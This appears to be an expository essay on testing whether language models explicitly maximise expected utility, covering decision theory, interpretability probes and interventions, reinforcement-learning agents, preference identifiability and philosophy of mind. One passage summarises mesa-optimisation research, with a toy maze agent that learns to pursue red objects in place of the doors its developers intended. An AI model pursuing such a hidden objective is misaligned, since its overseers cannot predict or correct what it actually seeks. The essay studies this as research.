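# Testing Whether an AI Model Explicitly Maximises Expected Utility

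## What it means to maximise expected utility explicitly

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. It ranks actions by the average of how much the agent values each possible outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is if the agent takes the action. Economists have used the theory to predict what people do, with mixed success, and philosophers mostly treat it as a standard for what people ought to do. Researchers now also ask whether it describes large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

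In its strongest form, the claim that a model explicitly maximises expected utility is about how the model chooses. The model assigns values to outcomes and probabilities to the outcomes of each action, combines these into an expected utility for each action, and takes the action with the highest. Many simpler processes would produce the same choices, so good choices alone don't show that a model uses this one.

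In symbols, and close to the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an action *a* is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility, a number for how much the agent values it. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret P(*o* | *a*) when an action is evidence about something it cannot influence, but in an ordinary gamble with stated odds the competing interpretations give the same probabilities.

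Utility differs from both money and reward. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, while a pauper could not, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. Reward is the score that developers feed back to a model during training. It shapes what the model does, but it may or may not produce anything inside the model that assigns numbers to outcomes.

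Suppose option A offers an 80% chance of a prize with utility 10, option B offers a 50% chance of a prize with utility 14, and winning nothing has utility 0. Then EU(A) = 0.8 × 10 = 8 and EU(B) = 0.5 × 14 = 7, so an expected utility maximiser picks A. An agent that considered only the size of the prize would pick B, while one that considered only the chance of winning would also pick A, but without calculating expected utility.

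The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If B's prize were worth 17, the prizes would keep the same ranking, but EU(B) would be 8.5 and B would win. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 3 and add 5, including the utilities of the "nothing" outcomes, the expected utilities become 29 and 26, and A still wins. So a researcher can look inside a model for the relative distances between outcomes, but not for a single correct number for each one.

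The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed measuring those distances through choices involving lotteries, which are options that yield several outcomes with given probabilities. An experimenter offers the agent either the prize worth 10 for certain or a chance of the prize worth 14, then adjusts that chance until the agent is indifferent. For the agent above, this happens at 10/14, or about 71%.

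In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function exactly when they obey four axioms: the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences are not circular, a small enough chance of a bad outcome never rules a gamble out, and a component that two lotteries share does not affect the choice between them. In 1954 Savage showed that the probabilities need not be given in advance. He derived both a utility function and a single probability function from an agent's preferences among acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world, provided those preferences satisfy his own axioms.

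### As-if and explicit maximisation

Both theorems start from an agent's preferences and guarantee that suitable numbers exist, but they do not explain how the agent arrives at those preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits several philosophers, among them Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, with the observation that fitting a probability function and a utility function to an agent does not show that the agent has either. The same choices can also be described in other ways. Suppose an agent has "confidences" of 1.6 in winning A's prize and 1.0 in winning B's. The 1.6 cannot be a probability, because no probability exceeds 1, but multiplying the confidences by the prizes' values gives 16 and 14, so this agent also picks A.

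Even if the figures must be proper probabilities, a single choice does not determine an agent's probabilities and values. An agent that chooses A might give A's prize an 80% chance and a value of 10, or a 40% chance and a value of 20. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) addresses this problem in language models by asking for the model's probability separately before inferring what the model values. Its framework leaves open whether language models decide by combining probabilities and values at all, which experiments would have to test.

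Economists have long been content with a weaker claim than explicit maximisation. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, reproduces a 1948 passage in which Milton Friedman and Savage answer the objection that nobody consults a utility curve before buying insurance. They replied that their hypothesis was only that people behave as if they calculated expected utilities, and that the sole test of it was whether it predicted accurately. They also considered the stronger claim that people really do the calculation, and found it unclear "what such an assertion would mean or how it could be tested". That was a fair thing to say about people in 1948, but the claim is easier to test on a neural network, because a researcher with access to the network can read its internal numbers, change some of them and run the same decision again.

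Philosophers who take expected utility as a norm often require no more than Friedman and Savage did. James M. Joyce (2005), in *Decision Theory*, treats it as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures and denies that a rational agent must use it as the procedure. Another tradition takes utilities and degrees of belief to be psychologically real. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls this reading mentalistic and contrasts it with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. He argues that the mentalistic reading is preferable when the aim is to describe an agent. Asking what a trained network does is a descriptive aim of this kind.

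A model behaves as if it maximises expected utility when some utility function and set of probabilities would reproduce its choices, whatever mechanism produced them. It maximises explicitly when it has separate internal states for probability and value, combines them, and selects the option with the highest result. A lookup table that stores the correct answer to a question about two gambles makes the right choice without doing any of this. Evidence for an explicit mechanism comes in degrees. The weakest is that the model's choices fit some utility function, which is true of any behaviour, and the strongest is that the model reuses the same internal parts in new decisions.

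*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) fitted utilities to seven language models' choices between pairs of outcomes in four domains (religion, animals, countries and policy), then used them to predict choices held back from the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and 88.9% of the time for the worst of the 28 combinations of model and domain. This is strong evidence that the models rank outcomes consistently. It does not show whether anything inside the models stores such a ranking, and choices between outcomes do not test whether the models weight value by probability. The paper's subtitle also refers to a gap between utility and behaviour.

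### Probabilities of outcomes and probabilities of actions

The phrase "assigns probabilities to actions", which people sometimes use to describe an expected utility maximiser, is ambiguous. On one reading, it is true of every language model for reasons unrelated to expected utility.

Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model asked to answer "A" or "B" to the gamble above might give the token "A" a probability of 0.9. This is an action probability, which is how likely the model is to give that answer. The formula uses outcome probabilities, such as the 80% chance of winning if one takes A. A model could put 0.9 on "A" because it had compared 8 with 7, or because "A" is a common answer to questions with two options.

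The second possibility does occur in practice. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers had language models play games against an opponent. They measured how likely each model was to choose the best response to the strategy it internally expected from that opponent, once with that response labelled "A" and once with it labelled "B". The labels did not affect the payoffs or the odds, but the models' action probabilities favoured one letter. When the researchers wrote the belief about the opponent into the prompt, the imbalance shrank and the models became more likely to choose the correct action when it was labelled "B".

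Researchers usually have to ask a model for its outcome probabilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asked models how likely an event was, given, for instance, the details of a patient, and separately asked for a yes-or-no decision about the same case. The likelihood a model states is an elicited probability. A model can state a probability and then decide without using it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) raises this possibility, then tests whether models' decisions follow their stated confidence.

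Decision theorists disagree about whether agents should assign probabilities to their own actions. One standard definition, due to Richard Jeffrey, computes P(*o* | *a*) as the probability of the action and the outcome together, divided by the probability of the action. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that an agent should not assign probabilities to the acts it is deliberating about. *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2020) cites Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz for the opposing view that such probabilities are meaningful and often necessary. Savage's version of the formula does not need them. Every version requires probabilities for outcomes, so a model's distribution over next tokens is not, by itself, evidence that the model has the outcome probabilities the formula needs.

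### Looking inside a network

A neural network turns its input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its activations are the intermediate numbers this arithmetic produces for a particular input. A probe is a simple model trained to read a quantity, such as the 80% in the gamble, from those activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see how the output changes. Ablation, the crudest kind of intervention, removes part of the network's activity, often by setting it to zero or to an average value.

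The difference between reading an internal quantity and changing it matters a good deal for the claim about expected utility. A successful probe shows that the 80% is present in the activations, but it might not affect anything the model does. Suppose a researcher shifts the internal quantity to correspond to 60%. If the model multiplies that quantity by the value of the prize, A's value to it falls from 8 to 6, below B's 7, and the model should switch to B.

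### Why people ask

Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where there is a long line of argument about systems that pursue goals. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) adapted this argument to trained networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer ran the search.

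Training searches through possible settings of a network's parameters, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that it might find a network that is itself an optimiser. They call the objective inside such a network its mesa-objective and distinguish it from the behavioural objective, which is whatever the network appears to pursue. The two can match throughout training and still differ from what the developers wanted. In their toy example, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go competently to the red objects. Nobody could have told from the training mazes alone whether the agent had learned to seek doors or red objects.

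An explicit expected utility maximiser is similar to this kind of optimiser, but the definitions differ because a planner that treats every result as certain can be an optimiser without having any probabilities to weigh. Both concepts matter for the same practical reason. If a model's choices come from a stored measure of value, finding that measure could help predict what the model will do in situations its developers never tried. If its choices come instead from a collection of habits, there is no such measure to find, and its behaviour in new situations depends on which habits apply.

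*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the second view of language models. It argues that a model faced with an ethically charged question continues the text along patterns learned from human writing, without listing the possible continuations, scoring each one with a utility function, or separating knowledge from values. The argument is based on how the models are built and trained, not on an experiment. Next-token prediction does not rule out explicit maximisation, because the computation that produces the prediction could in principle compare expected utilities.

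The question also bears on whether models have minds. Decision theorists commonly read the probability function as an agent's beliefs and the utility function as its desires. A network that really contained both functions, and used them together to choose actions, would have states that play some of the roles belief and desire play in people. Whether those states would count as beliefs and desires depends on which philosophical account of belief and desire one accepts.

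People disagree about whether to expect capable AI systems to become expected utility maximisers. The case for expecting it draws on money-pump arguments. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will trade A for B and B for C, then pay a small sum to get A back, ending where it began but with less money. According to the argument, more capable systems will tend to lose such exploitable patterns and so come to look more like maximisers. Critics answer that this conclusion is either empty or too strong. A participant in the online discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?* objects that every program behaves as if it maximised some utility function, and that no obvious restriction on the function rescues the claim. Philosophers also dispute that rationality requires maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational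 Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and infinite value as major challenges.

Another participant in the same discussion is more sympathetic to the theorems, but still grants that they only require an agent to act as if it first worked out probabilities and then picked the option with the highest expected value. Its internal architecture need not contain separate modules for the two jobs. His example is the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. So even if advanced AI behaves like an expected utility maximiser, we might not find a probability and a utility inside it.

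## Stating the claim so that rival mechanisms can be ruled out

To test for explicit maximisation, a researcher needs a list of the parts the mechanism must have and how they connect. For the earlier choice between options A and B, the mechanism looks like this:

```
            chance     value     product
Option A     0.8   ×    10    =     8   ---+

+---> compare ---> choose A
Option B     0.5   ×    14    =     7   ---+
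```

To explicitly maximise expected utility, a model must represent the probability and utility of each outcome that matters, multiply them, add the products for each option, compare the sums, and select the option with the highest sum. The probabilities and utilities must be separate enough that one could change while the other stayed the same.

The sum over outcomes in expected utility is easy to overlook. The logarithm of a product equals the sum of the logarithms, so a network could rank every gamble with a single prize by adding a score for the chance to a score for the prize. This is arguably just another way to multiply, and it doesn't work for an option that pays 10 half the time and 4 the other half, whose expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. A good set of test questions therefore includes options with more than one possible prize.

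### Five levels of evidence

We can sort the evidence for this mechanism into five levels. The ordering isn't standard in the literature, but it helps separate findings that sound alike. Different results would count against the claim at each level.

| Level | What a researcher must show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | One set of utilities and probabilities reproduces the model's choices | Choices that no permitted set reproduces, beyond random error |
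| Presence | The activations contain a probability and a value, readable separately | Only one overall score per option is readable, or the "probability" is just the chance of answering "A" |
| Use | Changing either quantity inside the network changes the choice | The quantity moves far enough to reverse the ranking, but the choice stays the same |
| Combination | A change in probability matters more when the outcome is worth more, and the highest sum wins | The change matters equally for small and large prizes, or the model passes over the highest sum |
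| Reuse | The same parts guide new kinds of decision | The parts matter only in the kind of question where the researcher found them |

The test for combination is the most specific to expected utility. If a researcher lowers the model's internal probability of A's prize from 80% to 60%, option A's value should fall by 2 units when the prize is worth 10 and by 4 when it is worth 20. If the model only added a bonus for likely prizes, A's value would fall by the same amount in both cases.

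Some negative results are stronger evidence against the claim than others. A probe may miss a probability because the network stores it in a form the probe cannot read, and an intervention may fail because the network holds a second copy elsewhere. A result showing that the network adds probability and utility instead of multiplying them is harder to reconcile with the claim.

### Systems whose workings are known

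Before applying these tests to a language model, it helps to know what results they should give on simpler systems. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, engineers have built agents that contain some of the required parts but not others.

A policy network outputs only action probabilities. Training makes an action more likely when good results have followed it. Given the gamble above, such a network might put 0.9 on A, and nothing in that output corresponds to the 80% or the 10. Its hidden layers could compute more than the output shows, and researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside some trained networks, but the design doesn't require any such computation.

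A Q-network, such as the DQN that DeepMind trained on Atari games, outputs one number per action. The number estimates the action's expected return, which is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except when it occasionally moves at random to explore.

The network learns the average reward for each action directly, although this looks like expected utility maximisation and reinforcement learning researchers do sometimes call the estimate an expected utility. If an action gives a reward of 10 on 80% of tries and nothing otherwise, the estimate settles near 8, and the network never needs to represent the 80% or the 10 separately. If the odds then fall to 60% and nothing the agent observes reveals the change, its estimate stays near 8 until further tries bring it down to 6. An agent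 that represented the probability and the value separately could use the new odds as soon as someone supplied them.

The agent closest to the diagram is C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built by changing what DQN outputs. For each action, C51 gives a probability to each of 51 possible returns, spaced evenly from −10 to 10. When *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared the two designs on similar networks, the size of C51's output layer was the number of actions times the number of possible returns. *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the rule for picking the best action in a state *s* as

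$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i} z_i\, p_i(s, a)$$

where *zᵢ* is a possible return and *pᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is its probability if the agent takes action *a*.

In a simplified version with three possible returns, 0, 5 and 10, an action that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an expected return of 0 + 1.5 + 5 = 6.5. Another action, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, has an expected return of 6, so the agent takes the first. A Q-network could make the same choice using only the numbers 6.5 and 6.

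The difference shows up when the agent's values change. Suppose a return of 5 is now worth 8 to the agent, while 0 and 10 keep their values. Under C51's probabilities, the expected value is now 7.4 for the action previously chosen and 7.8 for the other, so the choice reverses without any new learning. The original expected returns, 6.5 and 6, are not enough to work this out. Bellemare and colleagues chose actions by expected return and left other ways of choosing from the full distribution to future work.

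In the paper's *Space Invaders* example, three of the available actions fired the laser too early and eventually lost the game. C51 gave those actions a substantial probability of a return of 0, separate from the high returns that came with survival. A Q-network would average these returns into a single number.

C51 still falls short of the full claim in one respect, because it assigns probabilities to totals of reward rather than to events such as losing a ship. Its designers fixed the 51 possible totals in advance. If losing a ship became twice as bad, the agent would have to relearn its probabilities, because it has no separate value for that event to adjust.

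The agent also does its multiplying and summing outside the network, in ordinary program code that takes the network's probabilities as input. A search of the network alone would not find the product, though the whole agent computes it. The same issue arises for language models, where separate software picks the next token and the model may write out intermediate steps. A claim about "the model" should specify whether it includes that software and those written steps.

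MuZero, another DeepMind system, learns to predict the reward and the next internal state that would follow a move. It uses those predictions to search through possible futures and favours the moves that look best in the search. This is real planning, but the original MuZero predicts a single next state for each move, with no probabilities for alternatives. The probabilities it outputs are mainly action probabilities, which steer the search.

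| System | Outcome probabilities | Values | Product and sum | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | None required | None required | None required | Picks using action probabilities |
| Q-network | None required | One learned average per action | None required | Takes the highest value |
| C51 | One for each possible return | Fixed in advance | Yes, in the surrounding code | Takes the highest sum |
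| MuZero | None for alternative next states | Predicted rewards and state values | Averages over futures it has searched | Favours the most-searched move |

People can also build a maximiser around a language model's architecture. The online post *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of states, actions and rewards. A program then uses it to predict the total future reward for each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction. The Decision Transformer, a variant that needs less computation, instead predicts an action to go with a high reward that the user specifies. It can perform well without ever comparing the possible actions.

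A reply to the post describes how an explicit maximiser might choose badly. An agent offered a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill might wrongly predict that taking the ten will leave it with nothing. It then takes the five every time and never discovers the mistake. Foolish choices therefore don't refute explicit maximisation, since this agent still compares expected utilities and picks the highest.

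### Rival mechanisms in a language model

Nobody designed a language model to contain the parts in the diagram, so anyone testing for them has to consider what else could produce the same answers. The simplest rival mechanism is memory, since training text contains many worked examples about gambles and a model might reproduce the answer to one that resembles the question. Using new numbers and unfamiliar wording should reveal this, although a model that has memorised a general pattern may still answer correctly after quite large changes.

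A model could also have stored action values, like a Q-network. After training on a lot of advice, it might store a single favourable score for "buy insurance" and no separate estimates of the risk and the loss. *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* (Huang and Yuan, 2023) proposes interpreting ordinary language models in roughly this way. It treats a model's logits, the raw scores that are converted into token probabilities, as the values of actions. If "A" has a logit of 2.2 and "B" has 0, and these are the only two tokens, the standard conversion gives probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1. One can describe this output as a forecast of the next token or as a preference for "A".

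Huang and Yuan draw their evidence from tasks including translation. A model they trained to translate English into German scored 25.6 on a standard measure of quality when it took the highest-scoring token at each step, and 5.4 when they sampled from its probabilities. Searching for more probable whole sentences also made the translations worse beyond a certain point. Huang and Yuan take this as a reason to prefer interpreting the scores as values. Even if they are right, the values they describe are ordinal, so they rank the options without measuring how much better one is than another, which expected utility requires.

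Another rival mechanism compares the options attribute by attribute. For example, a model might pick the option with the better chance of winning unless the other prize is at least one and a half times as large. It picks A when B's prize is 14 and switches to B when the prize is 17, just as expected utility recommends. But if B offers a 70% chance of 14, its expected utility is 9.8 against A's 8, and the rule still picks A. Questions like this one, where the rule and the formula disagree, are far more useful for telling the two apart than hundreds on which they agree.

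The remaining rival mechanisms are harder to exclude because they may involve real calculation. A language model can imitate a character who reasons about expected utility, such as an economist, and a different prompt may produce a character with different values. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) treats personas as sub-agents within a model, each with its own distribution over outcomes. If this is roughly right, a researcher might find a working calculation whose utilities belong to the current character. Repeating the decision under several characters would show which utilities change with the character.

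A model may also be solving a problem it has been given. If it is told that the prizes are worth 10 and 14 and asked which gamble to take, it can multiply the numbers in the prompt and pick the gamble with the larger product. This is the arithmetic of expected utility, but the model has not supplied any values of its own. A better test describes the outcomes in words and leaves the model to decide how much each one matters.

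### Why choices alone cannot decide

Collecting more choices cannot rule out all these rivals, because some utility function fits any behaviour. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to whatever action the agent takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. If the agent takes B rather than A, then B has an expected utility of 1 and A has 0, whatever the odds and prizes. Even an agent that trades in circles and loses money each time maximises a utility function of this kind.

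A similar problem arises, less obviously, when Lee and colleagues set the utility of an outcome equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives it, a choice they base on how language models are trained. This suits their purpose, which is to work out when sub-agents benefit from combining. But because this utility is defined by the probability, no experiment could show that the model lacks it, and it provides no evidence that the model has a separate state for value.

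Work on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has studied this ambiguity in detail. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal. The set always includes a constant reward, because every behaviour is optimal when everything earns the same reward. To exclude it, they looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But if rewards may depend on the action itself, the 1-and-0 function does very well by this standard, so the result depends heavily on what the reward function is allowed to refer to.

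Observing an agent in more varied environments can help show what it wants. Suppose an animal always turns left in a maze with cheese at the left end. It may want the cheese or it may like turning left, and moving the cheese shows which. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an experimenter who can freely choose the environments needs only a small number of them to remove most of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, for agents whose choices are somewhat random, observing behaviour under the same reward function in two suitably different environments is typically enough to recover that function, up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition the two environments must meet.

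These results assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so, on the true odds. If its beliefs are also unknown, different combinations of beliefs and utilities can give an action the same expected utility. Suppose an agent carries an umbrella when it could leave it at home. It might give rain a probability of 0.5 and value carrying the umbrella at 4 in the rain and 2 in the dry, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 + 1 = 3. Or it might give rain a probability of 0.8 and value carrying the umbrella at 2.5 in the rain and 5 in the dry, which gives the same terms and total, 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 + 1 = 3.

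The same adjustment works for every other action. If the probability of rain is 0.5 and leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0 in the rain and 5 in the dry, its expected utility is 2.5. If we raise the probability of rain to 0.8 and the value in the dry to 12.5, its expected utility is still 2.5. Showing the agent a weather forecast doesn't distinguish the two descriptions, because both still predict the same choices as long as the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

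They do predict different choices if the agent accepts a stated probability. For example, a researcher could tell it that the chance of rain is exactly 60%. If carrying the umbrella is worth 4 in rain and 2 in dry weather, the agent should carry it, because carrying now scores 3.2 and leaving it scores 2. If those values are 2.5 and 5, the agent should leave it at home, because carrying scores 3.5 and leaving it scores 5. This is one reason to use gambles with stated odds, but the method works only if the agent believes the number and uses it. A researcher has to check that separately for a language model.

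Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an agent that may also be irrational in unknown ways. They divide the agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. An agent that picks A might be maximising a function that assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, using a planner that picks A whatever the rewards are, or minimising a function that assigns −1 to A and 0 to B. Observing more behaviour would not settle which, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume complete knowledge of how the agent would act in every situation.

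### What narrows the field

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose among many, isn't enough. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A short program can take any sensible description of an agent, compute what the agent does, and reward exactly that behaviour, so the 1-and-0 description is never much longer than the shortest description available. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length. Describing someone as wanting money and pursuing it competently is therefore about as simple as describing them as hating money and being perfectly incompetent at avoiding it. They argue that counting the program's running time doesn't solve the problem either.

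I think this argument leaves simplicity with more work to do than the paper's title suggests.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate descriptions are close to the shortest, but they only conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible description is much longer. A sensible description could be complicated and still be the shortest program that produces the behaviour, in which case the degenerate ones built from it would be slightly longer. Similar reasoning would also threaten physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists every event. Still, a difference of a few lines of code is weak evidence for choosing between opposite preferences, such as loving money and hating it.

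Restricting what utility may depend on makes the claim more testable. Suppose a researcher fixes a list of ten outcomes in advance and requires each to keep the same utility across every question, whatever the wording or the order of the options. "Choosing A" is not on the list, so the 1-and-0 function is ruled out. There are 45 pairs of outcomes, and a model that answered all 45 comparisons at random would produce a consistent ranking only about once in ten million attempts, so a good fit is evidence of consistent preferences. The drawback is that the researcher may leave out something the model's preferences depend on, such as how its answer will look to the user, and then mistake a consistent preference for an inconsistent one.

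Restrictions of this kind still leave rivals that make the same choices, and internal evidence can help tell them apart. The program that produces a trained network's behaviour is available for inspection, so nobody has to guess at the shortest program that would produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give an example of how internal evidence can settle a question about preferences. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls.

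Alice may call because she wants Bob's money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win, or because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his confidence that she will. In this situation, winning has exactly opposite utilities under the two motives, but her beliefs also differ, so she calls either way. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each motive. One estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could see which program Alice was running would know what she wanted.

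This works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represents that chance. Variables in a neural network come without labels, so a researcher has to justify any label, for example by checking that the quantity rises when Alice's cards improve and stays the same when only Bob's manner changes. How much a quantity must do to count as a belief about winning, or as a desire to win, is partly a philosophical question.

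## Choosing a standard for beliefs and desires

Suppose a researcher finds a quantity inside a language model that rises and falls with the chance of winning a gamble. This quantity influences the model's choices in only six gambles out of ten. Some philosophers of mind would say that the model has a belief about its chances but often fails to act on it. Others would say that a state with so little influence over action isn't a belief. They agree about the evidence, so more experiments of the same kind won't settle their disagreement.

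A researcher therefore needs to choose a standard before looking at the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to say that belief and desire require only consistent choices if the model's choices are consistent, or that internal states matter instead if the choices are erratic but a probe works. Almost any result would then confirm that the model has beliefs and desires.

Most of the philosophical discussion draws on four accounts of what beliefs and desires are.

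### Interpretivism

According to interpretivism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of it. Hattiangadi and Stefansson name Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis as its classic proponents. Dennett's version starts from a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. We can predict a chess computer's move without knowing anything about its program, by assuming that it wants to win and knows the position, then working out which move it ought to make. For Dennett, any system that we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires.

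Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts Lewis's interpreter with Davidson's, who sees only behaviour. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and must work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wanted the answer to include degrees of belief and desire, which correspond to probabilities and utilities. An interpreter of this kind studying an AI model could use probes and interventions as well as the model's choices.

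Any behaviour fits some utility function, so interpretation may look too easy. Dennett responded to this worry in *Real Patterns* (1991), arguing that a pattern is real if it can be described more briefly than by listing all the data. The function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does fails this test, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the agent does. "It wants money and knows the odds" passes, because we can use it to predict the agent's choices in gambles that nobody has yet offered.

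Ned Block used an imaginary machine to raise a harder problem. The machine stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, so it would seem to have beliefs and desires, but it only looks up entries in a table. Interpretivists can reply that such a table is too big to exist, so any real system that talks this well must be doing something cleverer. That reply is reasonable for open-ended conversation but not for a test of a few thousand gambles, because a table of those answers would fit on a phone.

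### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of tendencies. Someone who believes it will rain tends to take an umbrella, to feel surprised if the sky clears, and to conclude that the washing will get wet. In Eric Schwitzgebel's version, the tendencies cover outward behaviour, reasoning and conscious experience. A person who has only some of the typical tendencies is in between believing and not believing. Chalmers suggests that a language model may be in this position when its answer to a question depends on the wording of the prompt.

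The dispositional standard faces a difficulty because no belief has its own fixed set of actions. A person who expects rain and enjoys getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. In the umbrella example of the previous section, two agents with quite different beliefs and values made the same choices. Dispositionalists can answer that the two agents would still reason differently, because an agent that thinks rain 80% likely should also expect wet streets and a cancelled cricket match. But then anyone who adopts the dispositional standard has to test the model's inferences as well as its choices between gambles.

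Schwitzgebel's inclusion of conscious experience is also disputed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds no argument in his work that an account including it explains more than an account limited to behaviour and reasoning. Schwitzgebel has also proposed a modified concept, "belief\*", which sets the question of consciousness aside.

### Representationalism

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that a belief or desire is an internal state that stands for something. *AI Wellbeing* applies Fodor's three conditions to AI systems: the states must have contents that can be true or satisfied, they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

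This account needs a theory of what gives an internal state its content. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) surveys several. Fred Dretske's theory bases content on the information a state carries. A state carries the information that A's chance of winning is 80% if, under suitable background conditions, the state guarantees that the chance is 80%. This seems to leave no room for error, so Dretske fixed a state's content by the information it carried at the end of a learning period. The state can later occur when the chance is different, and then it misrepresents the chance.

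Fodor handled error differently. A cleverly painted mule may trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it, so the concept stands for zebras. Ruth Millikan and others appeal to the history of selection, and hold that a heart is for pumping blood and a mental state is for tracking whatever helped earlier versions of it survive. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training plays a similar role in a language model by keeping the settings that reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters here that training adjusts the settings in a useful direction while genetic mutation is random.

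These theories can leave it ambiguous what a state inside a gambling model represents. If every prompt in training gave honest odds, a state that tracks the chance of winning also tracks the percentage printed in the prompt. A researcher could separate the two by adding to the prompt that a known liar supplied the percentage. The state should then stop matching the printed percentage if it represents the chance of winning, but keep matching it if it represents the text.

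Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate a further problem using a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. But the activations may have merely recorded the moves, and the probe may have computed the board from them. Researchers therefore edited the apparent board representation in the activations, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited position. This is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the network was using a representation of the board.

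Dennett gave a well-known counterexample to the idea that beliefs must be internal representations. The designer of a chess program says of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This may be true and useful even if no part of the program encodes such a rule and the habit emerges from everything else the program does. Fodor replied that a mind has to represent the thoughts it works on, but not necessarily the rules it follows when working on them.

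Fodor's distinction helps with expected utility. A model that explicitly maximises expected utility needs states that represent the probability (80%) and the utility (10), but it doesn't need to represent the instruction to multiply them. A model can also recite the formula perfectly without using it.

### Functional-role accounts

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of what it does. Lewis (1972) starts with everyday truths about the mind, such as that seeing rain tends to make people believe it is raining. He replaces each mental term with a blank, then looks for states that together fill all the blanks. *AI Wellbeing* applies this approach to language agents, programs built around a language model that store their goals and plans as sentences. Because designers intend those sentences to work as people's goals and plans do, Lewis's approach suggests fairly directly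 that such agents can have beliefs and desires.

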